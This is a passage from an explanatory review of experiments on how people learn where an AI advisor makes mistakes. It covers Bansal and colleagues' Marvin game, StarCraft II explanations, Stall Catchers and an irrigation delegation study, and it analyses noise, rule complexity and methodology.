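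The team with the less accurate AI did better, so we can interpret this comparison without guessing how the researchers set the accuracy. It shows that knowing where an AI fails can help a team more than an extra five percentage points of AI accuracy. It doesn't show which rules are easiest to learn, because the players in the third group had to give up an old belief as well as form a new one.

### More features on the screen

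Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, and the companion study found the same. Adding a feature that plays no part in the failure rule doesn't change the share of objects the rule covers. For example, "red and square" covers a quarter of equally common objects whether the player sees two features or seven. The drop in scores therefore can't come from a change in Marvin's accuracy, even if the researchers didn't hold it constant.

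One reason extra features might hurt is that they give the player more possible rules to search. There are 4 possible conjunctions of two literals with two features and 84 with seven. The right conjunction has to fit the object that Marvin got wrong, so a single error rules out three quarters of them. With two features, only one candidate remains, and a player who knew that the rule had two literals could stop searching. With seven features, 21 candidates remain.

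The other reason is that objects repeat less often. Two features give four kinds of object, and a player will see each many times in 100 rounds. Seven features give 128 kinds, 32 of which fit a two-literal rule. She may never see the same failing object twice, so remembering individual objects won't help much and she has to find what the failures have in common. She also has more to look at in each round. The fall in scores could come from any of these changes, and a designer would need to know which one matters. Hiding an irrelevant feature would help with all of them, but telling the user which features to compare would help only with the search for the rule.

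### Why longer rules raised scores

Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of literals in a single conjunction from two to six. For a given number of visible features, scores rose with the number of literals, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious by their definition. They attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

How this works depends again on Marvin's accuracy. If all objects were equally common, more specific errors would be rarer, and players would lose less money by ignoring them. With accuracy fixed at 80%, errors were just as common under a long rule as under a short one, but they fell on fewer kinds of object. A conjunction of k literals leaves n − k features free to vary, so 2^(n−k) kinds of object fit it. With six visible features, a two-literal rule covers 16 kinds and a six-literal rule covers only one. That one kind would have to appear in a fifth of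 the rounds, while the other 63 kinds shared the rest. A player would almost certainly notice the same object coming up every few rounds and costing her 16 cents each time she trusted Marvin on it.

If Marvin fails on only one kind of object, a worker can learn to avoid that object without finding a rule. The worker who faced the small circles did something like this at first, when she began to compute on small red circles after Marvin had failed on one. Her belief was over-fitted only because the true rule had two literals. If the rule had had three, so that Marvin failed only on small red circles, her first guess would have been correct and she would have avoided the mistakes that followed. A worker who starts by remembering the exact objects Marvin failed on will do well when the rule has many literals and covers few objects.

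Searching for a rule would produce a different pattern. With six visible features, there are 60 possible conjunctions of two literals and 240 of four, so players who tried them one by one should find four literals much harder. Even after seeing an error, they would have 15 candidates left in both cases. Memory for individual objects explains the results for both literals and features, because an extra literal halves the number of failing kinds and an extra visible feature doubles it. A test could compare a two-literal rule with three visible features to a three-literal rule with four. Both leave two failing kinds, so players who rely on memory should do about equally well.

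This result seems to conflict with the workshop paper, in which Bansal and colleagues say the companion study showed that workers find it easier to model error boundaries with fewer literals. The two statements could both be true if they were counting literals across a whole rule, because a second conjunction adds literals without making the errors more specific. "(Red and square) or (small and circle)" and "red and square and small and striped" both have four literals, but the first covers more kinds of object than "red and square" does, and the second covers fewer. The number of literals by itself therefore doesn't predict how hard an AI's failures will be to learn. The result also doesn't contradict Feldman's finding that categories with longer formulas are harder, since that finding held among categories with the same number of members, and here the longer rules covered fewer objects.

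This suggests that a doctor may easily learn to recognise a very particular type of patient the AI gets wrong, even one that takes a long sentence to describe, if she sees such patients often. In practice, a narrow group is usually rare. She might meet such a patient only twice a year, and would then have few cases to remember or to infer a rule from. If the game fixed the number of errors, its players did not face this difficulty.

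### Sample, exclusions and statistics

Bansal and colleagues excluded the workers whose performance was in the bottom quarter, to remove what they called spam. Paid online workers do sometimes click without paying attention, and experimenters need some way to exclude them. But performance was also the outcome the experiment measured. A worker who accepts everything without looking earns about nothing, and so does an attentive worker who looks hard and never finds the rule, so excluding people by score removes both.

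The exclusion raises the average in every condition, which makes workers look like better learners than they were. It also affects the evidence that regret converged to zero for most of them, because it removed the people least likely to reach zero. The exclusion can also shrink or widen the difference between conditions. For example, assume that each condition has 25 workers, and that those who learn the rule earn $1.60 in the last 50 rounds while the rest earn nothing. If all 25 learn a simple rule and 19 of 25 learn a complex one, the averages are $1.60 and $1.22. Dropping the six lowest scorers from each group leaves 19 learners in both, and the difference disappears. If 20 learn the simple rule and 12 learn the complex one, the averages are $1.28 and $0.77, a difference of 51 cents. Dropping six from each group changes the averages to $1.60 and $1.01, and the difference grows to 59 cents.

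The researchers may instead have excluded the bottom quarter of all workers together; the paper doesn't make this clear. If they did, the harder conditions would have lost more people than the easier ones, and the results would understate how much harder they were. The researchers could have avoided these problems with a check that didn't use the score. For example, they could have added a few rounds with instructions to press a particular button, and excluded workers who pressed the other one.

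If the exclusion applied within each condition, about 19 workers remained in each. With two groups of that size, the averages must differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation to be significantly different at the 5% level in an ordinary t-test. Smaller effects could easily be missed or appear reversed by chance. The paper reports no significance tests or effect sizes for parsimony, literals or dimensionality. It states the direction of each result in the text and shows the amounts only in charts.

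The study's case rests more on the trends than on any one pair of conditions. Bansal and colleagues ran the game with several numbers of features and literals, and a steady rise or fall across several groups is less likely to be due to chance than a single difference between two groups of 19. The evidence on conjunctions is weaker because the study compared only one conjunction with two, which can't show whether adding a third would have as large an effect as adding the second.

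The companion study agreed about visible features, which gives some further support, but the same researchers ran it with the same software. Independent tests have been slow to appear. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, reports that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with AI.

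## The 2019 experiments on consistent and random failures

In the experiments on short and long rules, Marvin failed on every object that fitted his failure rule and on no others. Bansal and colleagues then varied how closely his errors followed the rule. They used four conditions, each given here as the chance of an error outside the rule, P(err|¬f), followed by the chance of an error inside it, P(err|f): (0, 1), (0, 0.85), (0, 0.7) and (0.15, 0.85).

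| Condition | Noise | Workers choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | None | Rose over the rounds and reached 100% |
| (0, 0.85) | One-sided | Rose over the rounds and reached 100% |
| (0, 0.7) | One-sided | Rose over the rounds and reached 100% |
| (0.15, 0.85) | Two-sided | Stayed close to 50% |

These results come from straight lines that the researchers fitted to the percentage of workers who chose correctly in each of 100 rounds. The line sloped upwards in the first three conditions and was almost flat in the last. The conditions (0, 0.85) and (0.15, 0.85) differ only in the first number, so the errors on objects that didn't fit the rule caused the difference in results. In the companion study on updates, which Bansal reprints in his dissertation, scores also fell as Marvin's errors became more random, and fell much further when the noise was two-sided.

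### What one error can prove

The 2019 paper doesn't explain why these stray errors did so much harm. One likely reason is that they limit what a player can conclude from a single round. Suppose Marvin fails on small circles, and a player is deciding between that rule and "red circles". She accepts his advice on a small blue circle and loses 16 cents. If the noise is one-sided, "red circles" must be wrong, because under that rule Marvin would never fail on a blue object. If the noise is two-sided, he could have failed by chance even under "red circles", so the error favours "small circles" by only about 5.7 to 1 (0.85/0.15), as in the earlier example of the doctor with two theories.

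The table shows what she can conclude from a small blue circle if she knows the two probabilities and started with no preference between the rules.

| Condition | Marvin is wrong | Marvin is right |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | "Red circles" is impossible | "Small circles" is impossible |
| (0, 0.85) | "Red circles" is impossible | 6.7 to 1 for "red circles" |
| (0, 0.7) | "Red circles" is impossible | 3.3 to 1 for "red circles" |
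| (0.15, 0.85) | 5.7 to 1 for "small circles" | 5.7 to 1 for "red circles" |

A lucky success can mislead her in any noisy condition, and slightly more in (0, 0.85) than under two-sided noise. But under one-sided noise, the next error on a small blue circle corrects her permanently. No single round can do that under two-sided noise, where two relevant rounds cancel each other out about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15).

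Even so, 100 rounds provide enough evidence to find the rule. Suppose small circles make up a fifth of the objects, half of them red and half blue, and the six other kinds of object are equally common. The player will meet about 10 small blue circles and 13 large red ones, and for these objects the rules "small circles" and "red circles" give different predictions. Marvin's results will support the first rule on about 20 of them and the second on three or four. A player who saw each time whether Marvin had been right, and kept a full tally, would have almost no doubt which of the two rules was correct. The workers therefore probably had trouble using the evidence. They had to remember it, they didn't know how noisy Marvin was, and they had many more than two rules to choose from.

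They may also have collected less of it, since a player who judges Marvin by her earnings learns only from the advice she accepts. This hardly matters under one-sided noise, because she should avoid the objects she learns to avoid. But under two-sided noise, an isolated error can lead her to avoid a kind of object on which Marvin is usually right, and she then no longer sees the successes that would change her mind.

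The experiments on longer rules suggested that workers often remembered the particular objects Marvin had failed on. With one-sided noise, this is enough to learn when to override Marvin. A player who accepts everything at first, then always overrides a kind of object once Marvin has failed on it, will end up overriding only small circles. With two-sided noise, Marvin can also fail on the other six kinds. Each comes up about 13 times in 100 rounds and has about an 88% chance of at least one error, so the same player would end up overriding nearly everything.

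Overall, she would make the best available choice in about 53% of rounds, which is close to what Bansal and colleagues found. But her rate would fall from 80% at the start to about 30% at the end, whereas the rate they measured stayed flat, so workers can't all have followed this strategy strictly. Some may have gone back to accepting advice on an object after a while, or waited for two errors before avoiding it.

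### What workers stood to earn

Two-sided noise also gave workers less reason to learn the rule. The table gives the average earnings, in cents, from accepting a piece of advice. Overriding advice always earns nothing.

| Condition | Object fits the rule | Object doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −16 | 4 |
| (0, 0.85) | −13 | 4 |
| (0, 0.7) | −10 | 4 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | −13 | 1 |

In all four conditions, the best policy is to override Marvin on objects that fit the rule and accept its recommendation on the rest. But under two-sided noise, Marvin is right about the rest 85% of the time, barely above the 80% at which accepting breaks even. Accepting therefore earns only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent a round on average.

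A worker could hardly have discovered this small advantage from experience. If she accepted advice on 80 objects that didn't fit the rule, Marvin's observed success rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a true rate of 85% would be only a little over one standard error above break-even. She could know exactly which objects Marvin tends to fail on and still have no good evidence that accepting its advice on the others is worthwhile.

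Accepting advice is also a gamble under two-sided noise. A worker who knows the rule from the start and follows the best policy for 100 rounds, 80 of them with objects that don't fit, can expect to earn 80 cents, but about one time in twelve she'll finish with a loss. If she computes every time, she can't lose anything. If she minds losing a cent more than about 1.4 times (3.4/2.4) as much as she likes gaining one, she would do better, by her own preferences, to compute every time. Under one-sided noise, the advice she accepts once she knows the rule is always right, so even a very cautious worker should accept it.

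### What 50% correct could mean

A result near 50% could mean that workers never learned the rule, or that they learned it but were too cautious to act on it. Its meaning depends partly on what counts as a correct choice. The chart's vertical axis is labelled "% Correct", and the caption refers to workers who chose "the optimal action". Choices could be scored by policy, where a worker is correct if she overrides the advice on objects that fit the rule and accepts it on all others, whatever the outcome. They could also be scored by outcome, where she is correct if she accepts advice that proves right or overrides advice that proves wrong.

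Without noise, scoring by policy and scoring by outcome give the same result. With noise, a worker who always follows the best policy scores 100% by policy but averages less by outcome. If a fifth of objects fit the rule, her average by outcome is 97% in (0, 0.85), 94% in (0, 0.7) and 85% in (0.15, 0.85). The workers' score under two-sided noise is therefore too low to be a side effect of the scoring. A worker who makes the best choice in half the rounds of that condition averages 50% by either method, because the best choice turns out right 85% of the time and the other choice 15% of the time.

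Workers could have scored above 50% without learning anything, since accepting all the advice would have scored 80% by policy or 71% by outcome. To average 50%, they must have overridden between 37.5% and 62.5% of the advice on objects that didn't fit the rule, so they were rejecting a lot of advice that was worth taking. Quite different behaviour could have produced the same average.

| What workers did | Average correct | Average earnings in 100 rounds |
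|---|---|---|
| All pressed the buttons at random | 50% | −$0.90 |
| Half accepted everything and half overrode everything | 50% | −$0.90 |
| All knew the rule, but accepted only 37.5% of the other advice | 50% | $0.30 |

The flat line is some evidence that workers learned little, since one might expect learning to make it rise. But the rise could have been small. If workers began by pressing at random and then learned to override on every object that fits the rule, while acting as before on the others, their score would rise by only 10 points when scored by policy and 7 when scored by outcome. That gain would disappear if they also came to trust the AI modestly less on the other objects. The lower scores in the companion study don't show that workers learned little either, because even a worker who knows the rule perfectly earns only a quarter as much under two-sided noise as under one-sided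 noise.

Bansal and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by reporting how often workers accepted advice on objects that fitted the rule and on objects that didn't. Equal rates would mean that workers hadn't learned where Marvin failed. A low rate on objects that fitted the rule and a moderate rate on the others would mean that workers had learned this but were being cautious.

A new experiment could also lower the penalty for accepting wrong advice from 16 cents to 4. The best policy would stay the same, but accepting advice on objects that don't fit the rule would earn an average of 2.8 cents instead of 1, and accepting it on objects that fit the rule would lose an average of 2.8 cents. If workers then did much better with the same noise, the stakes would explain much of the 2019 result. Telling some workers the rule in advance would be a more direct test, because if they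 still turned down good advice, it couldn't be because they had failed to learn the rule.

### When distrusting right advice is correct

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that more noise made Marvin harder to trust and to learn, even when the noise was one-sided. They base this on the (0, 0.7) condition, which had clearly more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it.

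Workers who knew the rule perfectly would have produced the same pattern. In (0, 0.7), Marvin is right about 30% of the objects that fit the rule. A worker should still override on all of them, because accepting loses 10 cents on average and she can't tell which ones Marvin will get right. If a fifth of the objects fit the rule, 100 rounds will include about six in which Marvin is right and overriding is still the best choice, compared with about three in (0, 0.85) and none in (0, 1). An increase in such rounds therefore can't by itself show that workers hadn't learned the rule.

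The remark would be better evidence if these rounds involved objects that didn't fit the rule, where each override gives up 4 cents. The chart doesn't show whether they did, because it marks each round by whether Marvin was right, not by whether the object fit the rule.

It is also unclear here whether choices were scored by outcome or by policy. In a round where Marvin was right, Bansal and colleagues took a low percentage of correct choices to mean that few workers trusted Marvin. If the object fitted the rule, that reading is valid only if choices were scored by outcome. If they were scored by policy, a low percentage would mean that most workers trusted Marvin when they should have overridden. The statement that correct choices reached 100% fits scoring by policy better, since workers with perfect knowledge would average only 94% by outcome in (0, 0.7). This isn't decisive, though, because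 a fitted straight line can end higher than the average of the points near it.

Even so, one-sided noise may well slow learning. In (0, 0.7), a player who accepted everything would see about 14 errors in 100 rounds instead of 20, along with six successes where the rule predicted errors. But the upward slope in all the one-sided conditions suggests that workers overcame any delay within the game.

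### Whether the conditions were otherwise equal

Changing the two probabilities also changes how often Marvin is right, unless the experimenter adjusts something else to compensate. As with the longer rules, the paper doesn't give Marvin's accuracy in each condition. The researchers could have held the share of objects that fit the rule constant and let the accuracy vary, or the other way around. The table shows both possibilities, starting from a condition without noise in which a fifth of objects fit the rule and Marvin is right 80% of the time.

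| Condition | Accuracy if 20% of objects fit the rule | Objects that fit if accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 80% | 20% |
| (0, 0.85) | 83% | 24% |
| (0, 0.7) | 86% | 29% |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 71% | 7% |

If the share of objects that fitted the rule stayed the same, two-sided noise made Marvin considerably less accurate, and workers may have overridden it more often simply because it was wrong more often. If accuracy stayed the same, only about seven objects in 100 fitted the rule in the two-sided condition. Of Marvin's 20 errors, 14 would have fallen on other objects, so a player looking for what the errors had in common would have found the pattern in fewer than a third of them. Either way, the two-sided condition differed in more than how regularly the same failures occurred.

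Excluding the lowest-scoring quarter of workers could also have widened the gap between the two conditions. If a fifth of objects fitted the rule in every condition, a worker who accepted everything under two-sided noise would lose $1.80 in 100 rounds, while one who overrode everything would break even. Dropping the lowest scorers would therefore remove mostly trusting workers and make the remaining group look more cautious. In (0, 0.7), accepting everything would earn $1.20 and overriding everything would again earn nothing, so the exclusion would remove mostly cautious workers.

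Another weakness is that each condition seems to have used only one sequence of errors. The chart labels every round as one in which Marvin was right or wrong and gives the percentage of workers who chose correctly in it, which makes sense only if he erred in the same rounds for everyone in a condition. A stray error or lucky success in round 3, for example, could then have misled the whole group. Giving each worker a different random sequence would have averaged out such effects, but hiring more workers wouldn't have.

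### Combinations the study didn't test

The study had only one two-sided condition, so it can't show how many stray errors it takes to prevent learning. Adding a (0.05, 0.85) condition would help. Accepting on objects that don't fit the rule would then earn 3 cents on average, close to the 4 cents under one-sided noise, but no single error would be conclusive. If workers still failed to improve, weak incentives would be a poor explanation.

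Bansal and colleagues did not report combining noise with more complex rules. The effects of noise and complexity might add up, or each might make the other worse. Suppose Marvin fails on red squares and small circles, which each make up a tenth of the objects, with the two-sided noise of the 2019 study. In 100 rounds, he would make eight or nine errors on red squares, as many on small circles, and about 12 on everything else. The errors outside the rule would outnumber those from either half of it. If the rule were instead a single conjunction covering a fifth of the objects, he would make about 17 errors that followed the rule and the same 12 that didn't.

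The noise experiment also stopped after 100 rounds, so the flat line could mean either that people never learn under two-sided noise or that they need more time. The longer game that Bansal and colleagues used to study updates doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because Marvin changed halfway through it. A doctor who used the same classifier for years would see far more cases than any worker did, though more slowly and with more time to forget them.

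Finally, the study produced random errors with fixed probabilities, so it didn't test errors that only look random because the user can't see their cause, like those of the classifier that failed on patients with falling haemoglobin. The researchers could have tested such errors by making Marvin fail on every object with a certain hidden content, while the player saw only colour and shape. Unlike random errors, these would repeat whenever the same object came back, and the player could predict them if they were able to look inside. A doctor puzzled by a classifier's errors can sometimes get the missing information by ordering another test or asking the patient a question. Players facing Marvin's random errors couldn't do this, so the experiment can't show whether people would think to look for a missing feature, or how often they would find it.

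## Tests in richer tasks, 2021 to 2026

Players of the 2019 game could judge Marvin's advice only from the cases where it had failed before. Later experiments gave people tasks they could partly do themselves, such as commanding soldiers in a video game, reading microscope videos or forecasting how much water a crop needs. In these tasks, people can sometimes tell that advice is wrong by looking at the case. They also have more features to search through when learning where the AI errs, and firmer ideas about which cases should be hard for an AI.

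### A short rule that players didn't find

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes tests with an AI helper that had learned the game by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with a neural network). The researchers planted failure rules in the helper. One rule made it fail when the enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and there was an odd number of Marines, the soldiers defending the base. Overall, the helper failed in about a third of the waves of attackers. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* documents a version of the game in which the player can either command the squad of Marines or hand it over to the AI, which corresponds to overriding or accepting advice.

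Without explanations, players did not improve significantly, even though the rule is one conjunction of two literals, the same length as the rules that most workers learned in 2019. One difference is that Marvin's players saw at most seven features, while a battlefield has the position, health and size of every group of soldiers. Twenty yes-or-no features would allow 760 conjunctions of two literals.

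The other difference is that "odd number of Marines" is a strange literal. A player can see at a glance whether her squad is large or small, but she has to count to know whether it has an odd number of Marines. She also can't find the rule by following a trend, because a squad of seven fails while squads of six and eight succeed. If we treat each Marine as a feature with two values, alive or dead, then losing any one of them switches the outcome. Type VI, the hardest of the six categories that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested, has the same structure.

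Under this rule, a player who noticed only the quadrant would see the helper fail there about half the time, if odd and even squads were equally common, and never elsewhere. The regular rule would look to her like one-sided noise, with more noise on that side than Marvin's players ever faced.

The lack of improvement is weak evidence that people can't find such rules. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* gives no sample size or test statistics and refers readers elsewhere for the full findings. If there were few players or few waves, the study could have missed real learning.

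### Telling players why the helper acted

Once players had explanations, they got better at choosing when to use the helper and avoided its failures. They spent about an hour with the explanation system. According to XAITK, the system gave explanations in a review after each episode of play. These were counterfactuals, statements of what the AI would have done in a different situation. For example, it would have moved elsewhere if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen.

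To produce these statements, the developers recorded several hundred episodes and fitted a model that linked the AI's actions to variables people can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half. The software then looked for changes to those variables that would have changed the action. The model was more than 99% accurate on episodes held back for testing. That figure measures how well the model predicts what the AI does, which is its decision boundary. The player still has to work out whether the action was a good one. An explanation that mentions an odd number of Marines may help, because a competent helper would have no reason to base its actions on that.

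The rules in a model like this can use only the variables its designers gave it. Researchers who had planted the failures knew which variables to include. If nobody had planted the failures, a designer might never think to include whether a number is odd, and the explanations would then not help the player. Masalonis's proposal to train air traffic controllers had the same limitation.

*CAMEL*, the account by the developer, Charles River Analytics, reports that players formed more accurate mental models, followed the agent in situations where it did well but not where it did badly, and scored higher. It gives no numbers for these results. The comparison was between play before and after the explanations, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Players had not improved before the explanations, which counts against that, though not decisively if they had played only a few waves by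 then.

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that explanations significantly increased people's trust in a game-playing AI and their acceptance of it. But more trust is an improvement only where the AI is right. If people trusted a helper more in every quadrant, including the bottom left, their mental model of it would be worse than before.

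### Correct explanations that players rejected

Some StarCraft players didn't believe a correct explanation of an AI's failure because no human would fail that way. They seem to have thought that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI, an assumption people also make about language models.

Their doubts were somewhat reasonable, since few people have seen a soldier or a program that fights badly in odd-numbered groups. Suppose a player starts out thinking it 1,000 times more likely that the helper fails at random in half of the bottom-left waves than that it fails there whenever the number of Marines is odd. Each bottom-left wave that matches the odd-number rule doubles the odds in that rule's favour, so after ten such waves she should think the two theories about equally likely. If a quarter of all waves involve that quadrant, this would take about 40 waves, and she would have to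 count her Marines each time.

The number of literals doesn't measure this obstacle. "Small circles" and "bottom left with an odd number of Marines" have the same number of literals, but a player would accept the first after seeing a few errors and might reject the second even when told it is true. Marvin's players didn't face this obstacle because they had no reason to expect Marvin to err more on one shape than another.

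### Why unequal error rates make a noisy boundary

Many classifiers make more errors of one type than the other. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this on Stall Catchers, a website where volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or has stalled. Participants all had experience of the task, but their skill varied widely. They did 150 trials, at first alone and later with recommendations from a simulated assistant. The researchers tuned three assistants to have equal overall accuracy but to differ in how often they were right about stalled vessels and about flowing ones.

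An assistant can report a flowing vessel as stalled (a false alarm) or a stalled vessel as flowing (a miss). Designers can reduce one kind of error, but increase the other, by changing how confident the assistant must be before it reports a stall. The table uses made-up rates to show what a user would see if half the vessels were stalled.

| Assistant | Right about stalled vessels | Right about flowing vessels | Wrong when it says "stalled" | Wrong when it says "flowing" |
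|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to catch stalls | 90% | 60% | 31% | 14% |
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Tuned to avoid false alarms | 60% | 90% | 14% | 31% |

All three assistants are right 75% of the time. A developer who has the correct labels can say that the first assistant errs mostly on flowing vessels. The user can't apply that rule, because she is trying to find out whether the vessel is flowing. She can see the recommendation, so her best rule is "it errs when it says 'stalled'", which is a single literal with heavy two-sided noise. In the earlier notation, P(err|f) is 0.31 and P(err|¬f) is 0.14. In the 2019 two-sided condition, where workers didn't improve, these values were 0.85 and 0.15.

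Such a difference is hard to notice. In 100 recommendations, the first assistant would give "stalled" 65 times, 20 of them wrong, and "flowing" 35 times, five of them wrong. Even if the user learned the correct answer every time and kept an exact record, the gap between the two error rates would be only about two standard errors. Noticing it wouldn't by itself change her decision, because both recommendations are still right more often than wrong.

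The pattern is stronger when one class is rare. If only a tenth of the vessels were stalled, the same assistant, with the same tuning, would be wrong 80% of the time when it labeled a vessel "stalled" and 2% of the time when it labeled one "flowing". The user would then have a rule worth acting on.

People may respond to an imbalance in an AI's errors without being able to describe it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that earlier research found that misses and false alarms affect people's use of automation unequally. They add that it is unclear whether this happens because one type of error is more noticeable or because it damages trust more. Inkpen and colleagues cite work by Kocielnik and colleagues on two versions of a scheduling assistant, both 50% accurate. One version avoided false alarms and the other avoided misses,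 and people perceived their accuracy differently.

### Rejecting bad advice without knowing the pattern

The tuning did affect how well people worked with the assistants. Participants in Stall Catchers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so when the assistant had fewer misses and more false alarms, they could reject its mistakes more easily and their accuracy improved.

They didn't need to learn the assistant's error boundary to do this. A user who sees blood moving in a vessel can reject the advice "stalled" whatever she believes about the assistant. Suppose she spots 80% of false alarms and 40% of misses, and never rejects correct advice. Over the 100 vessels in the example, the assistant tuned to catch stalls makes 20 false alarms and five misses, and she corrects 18 of these 25 errors, leaving seven. The assistant tuned to avoid false alarms makes five false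 alarms and 20 misses, and she corrects 12, leaving 13, even though the two assistants are equally accurate.

The volunteers achieved good teamwork differently from Marvin's players, because they could check each recommendation to some extent. A doctor who can examine the patient is closer to the volunteers' situation, but she is more like Marvin's players if the AI predicts something she can't judge, such as who will be readmitted because of a fall.

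How much this helps depends on the user's skill. Inkpen and colleagues report that novices improved with the assistant but remained less accurate than it was, so they would have done better by accepting all its advice. Highly proficient users could generally tell when to follow it, and mostly kept or improved their accuracy. Results varied most among people who were about as accurate as the assistant. For them, neither always accepting its advice nor always trusting their own judgment is a good rule, and knowing where the assistant fails would be especially useful.

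### Distrust that spreads to another task

The rule for when an AI fails can also be as simple as which task it is doing. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, given the sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For one crop, they told participants to ignore temperature and focus on wind, which made the task fairly easy. For the other, participants had to work out for themselves how the weather affected the crop's water needs. They could make each forecast themselves or delegate it to an AI, which was really a formula the researchers controlled.

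Depending on the condition, the AI made the best possible forecasts for both crops or for only one. When it was bad at a crop, its average error on that crop was larger than people's own. Participants therefore had to learn a one-literal rule based on the crop's name, which was on their screen. They first saw 20 rounds with the AI's forecasts and errors for both crops, then made ten practice forecasts of their own with full feedback. They got no feedback in the ten rounds that counted.

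Her decision about the crop on which the AI was good shouldn't have depended on how the AI did on the other crop. Erlei and colleagues call this choice independence. They tested it in two environments. In one, the crops' water needs varied slightly at random in every round. In the other, the needs followed the formula exactly in 80% of rounds and could be far from it in the rest. The table shows how often people delegated the crop on which the AI was as good as possible.

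| Crop | Random variation | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, every round | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, one round in five | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, every round | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, one round in five | 71% | 82% |

The AI lost 11 points on the easy crop in both environments when it made errors on the hard one, although its easy forecasts were just as good. Both differences were significant in t-tests (p = 0.034 and 0.038). People hadn't limited their distrust to the crop it forecast badly. For the hard crop, the five-point fall wasn't significant, but there was a significant 11-point rise (p = 0.015), which Erlei and colleagues hadn't expected. In that condition, the AI was always moderately wrong about the easy crop, which may have made its many exact forecasts for the hard crop more impressive by contrast. Because this unexpected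 result came from one of four comparisons, it needs to be replicated before it can support much.

People used the rule to some extent. When the AI was bad at the easy crop, people who forecast better than the AI delegated to it 10% to 20% of the time, while those who forecast worse delegated about 55% of the time. For the hard crop, the AI's errors reduced delegation among both good and bad forecasters. Without a method of their own, people seemed less able to judge whether they would do better than the AI.

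Some spread of distrust can be sensible, since an AI that misjudges one crop might well misjudge another. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that because the two tasks were similar, people could have been encouraged to judge the AI's skill at irrigation as a whole. But participants had already seen 30 rounds of its errors on each crop, which should have outweighed a guess based on the crops' similarity. In Muir and Moray's milk plant, distrust spread within a component but not beyond it, and Erlei and colleagues' participants may have seen the AI as one component with two functions.

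Distrust can also spread from one AI system to others. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, a 2026 paper, reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The paper's explanation is that people appear to think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If one AI errs only on a narrow class of cases, someone who uses several could still end up rejecting good advice from the others.

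### Knowing where the AI is good and still not using it

The irrigation experiment also measured people's beliefs separately from their choices, which the 2019 noise experiment couldn't do. In the environment with large but rare variations, the AI's errors on the hard crop didn't significantly change people's confidence in its forecasts for the easy crop or their estimates of how accurate those forecasts were, but people delegated the easy crop to it less often. Their general trust in the system had fallen, which seems to have affected their choices.

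In the other environment, the AI's poor performance on the hard crop also changed people's beliefs. They had less confidence in its easy forecasts and thought it had a smaller advantage over them. A designer would need different remedies for these two cases. Showing users the AI's record on each task might correct a mistaken belief, but it wouldn't help someone who already knows the record and still feels uneasy.

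Unlike in Marvin's game, the randomness affected the person as well as the AI, so small variations in every round kept both from making exact forecasts. When the AI was good at both crops, participants who faced constant variation rated their confidence in their own forecasts for the hard crop at 2.08 out of 5, against 2.42 for those who faced rare variations. They also delegated the hard crop slightly more often, 78% against 71%, but this difference was significant only after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk and skill with numbers. So noise doesn't necessarily make people rely less on an AI if they know it affects them too.

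### Rules, noise, feedback and time

These experiments differ in nearly everything that could make an error boundary easier or harder to learn.

| Task | Failure rule | Why errors can look random | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | Two literals, one of them an odd number | The player doesn't count the Marines | Waves of attackers, plus about an hour with explanations |
| Blood vessels | One literal, the assistant's own answer | Both answers are sometimes wrong | 150 trials, the first ones without the assistant |
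| Irrigation | One literal, the name of the crop | In some conditions, large errors came only half the time | 30 rounds with feedback, then 10 without |

People made some use of the crop rule but showed no sign of finding the rule about Marines without help. The crop rule was shorter, but it was also visible on the screen and more believable. Participants in the irrigation task saw the AI's result in every training round, while a StarCraft player who commands her own squad doesn't find out how the helper would have done. The irrigation task also took only about 20 minutes, judging by the average pay and hourly rate that Erlei and colleagues report. Because of these differences, we can't say how much of the gap came from the length of the rule.

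An experiment could separate these influences by keeping one task and changing only the rule for when the AI errs. In the irrigation task, for example, the AI could fail on one crop in every round for one group, on both crops on hot, windy days for a second, and at random for a third. All three groups would see the same number of errors and get the same feedback. *Navigating AI Errors*, which appeared online on July 30, 2026, concerns this kind of comparison.

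The age of these AIs matters less than it would in a test of what AI can do, because the researchers chose the mistakes. The blood vessel assistants were simulations and the irrigation AI was a formula, so a stronger model could have served the same purpose. But choosing the mistakes also guaranteed that there was a pattern to find, and a person starting work with a real system can't be sure there is one.

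## Language models since 2024: failures people expect and failures that occur

Unlike the players of the 2019 game, people who start using a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language) already have firm ideas about what should be hard for it. If it fails where they expect, they can learn its error boundary from a few cases, or guess it without seeing any. When it fails elsewhere, even a boundary that can be stated in five words can be hard to learn, because they first have to give up what they already believe about where it fails. The StarCraft players who rejected a correct explanation because no human would fail that way never gave up their original belief.

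### Judging an AI by what people find hard

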